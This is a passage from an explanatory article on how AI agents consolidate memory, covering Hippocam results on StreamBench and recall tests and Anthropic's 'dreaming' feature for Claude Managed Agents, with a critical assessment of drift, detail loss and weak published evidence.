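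Hippocam also has some of the better evidence on longer use. In StreamBench, the agent diagnosed patients in one stream and chose software functions in another, and received the correct answer after each attempt. *Use and Disuse* extends both streams from 150 to 300 tasks. Accuracy was higher in the second half of each stream, at about 10% lower cost per task, although receiving the correct answers probably helped.

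The evidence that keeping the originals helps comes mainly from tests of factual recall rather than skill at tasks. When the agent had to reason about facts that had changed during a 64,000-token history, turning off its access to the originals lowered accuracy from 41% to 27%, which shows that the summaries had lost useful information. Even with access to the originals, accuracy was 97% for a 6,000-token history and only 41% for the 64,000-token one, so saving a record doesn't ensure that the agent will find it.

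### Anthropic's "dreaming"

Commercial products have also begun to use delayed consolidation. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its service for building and running agents (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, explains that agents write notes as they work, and that these notes accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries.

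A dream is a separate job in which a Claude model reads an existing memory and between one and 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new memory. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds patterns it finds across sessions. The job takes from minutes to a few hours, and the developer pays for the tokens it uses.

Dreaming never changes the original memory, so if the new version is worse, the developer can delete it and keep the old one. This offers good protection against context collapse. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can review the changes or let dreaming update the memory automatically. Automatic updates remove much of this protection, because people may not notice a gradual loss of detail until the agent fails.

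Keeping only the latest value could cause errors when two conflicting values are each correct under different conditions, as with the mirrored controls in the ARC-AGI-3 game. A good consolidator would keep both and state when each applies.

Repeated dreams could also drift. If each one starts from the previous dream's output, the model is again rewriting its own text, and it can check an old lesson only if it receives the transcript of the relevant session. Anthropic has published no controlled test of dreaming over many rounds. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in the legal-technology company Harvey's own tests. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started at about 17% or lower. Anthropic gives no details of the tasks or the comparison, so the result is weak evidence of how dreaming would affect an agent that already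 works well.
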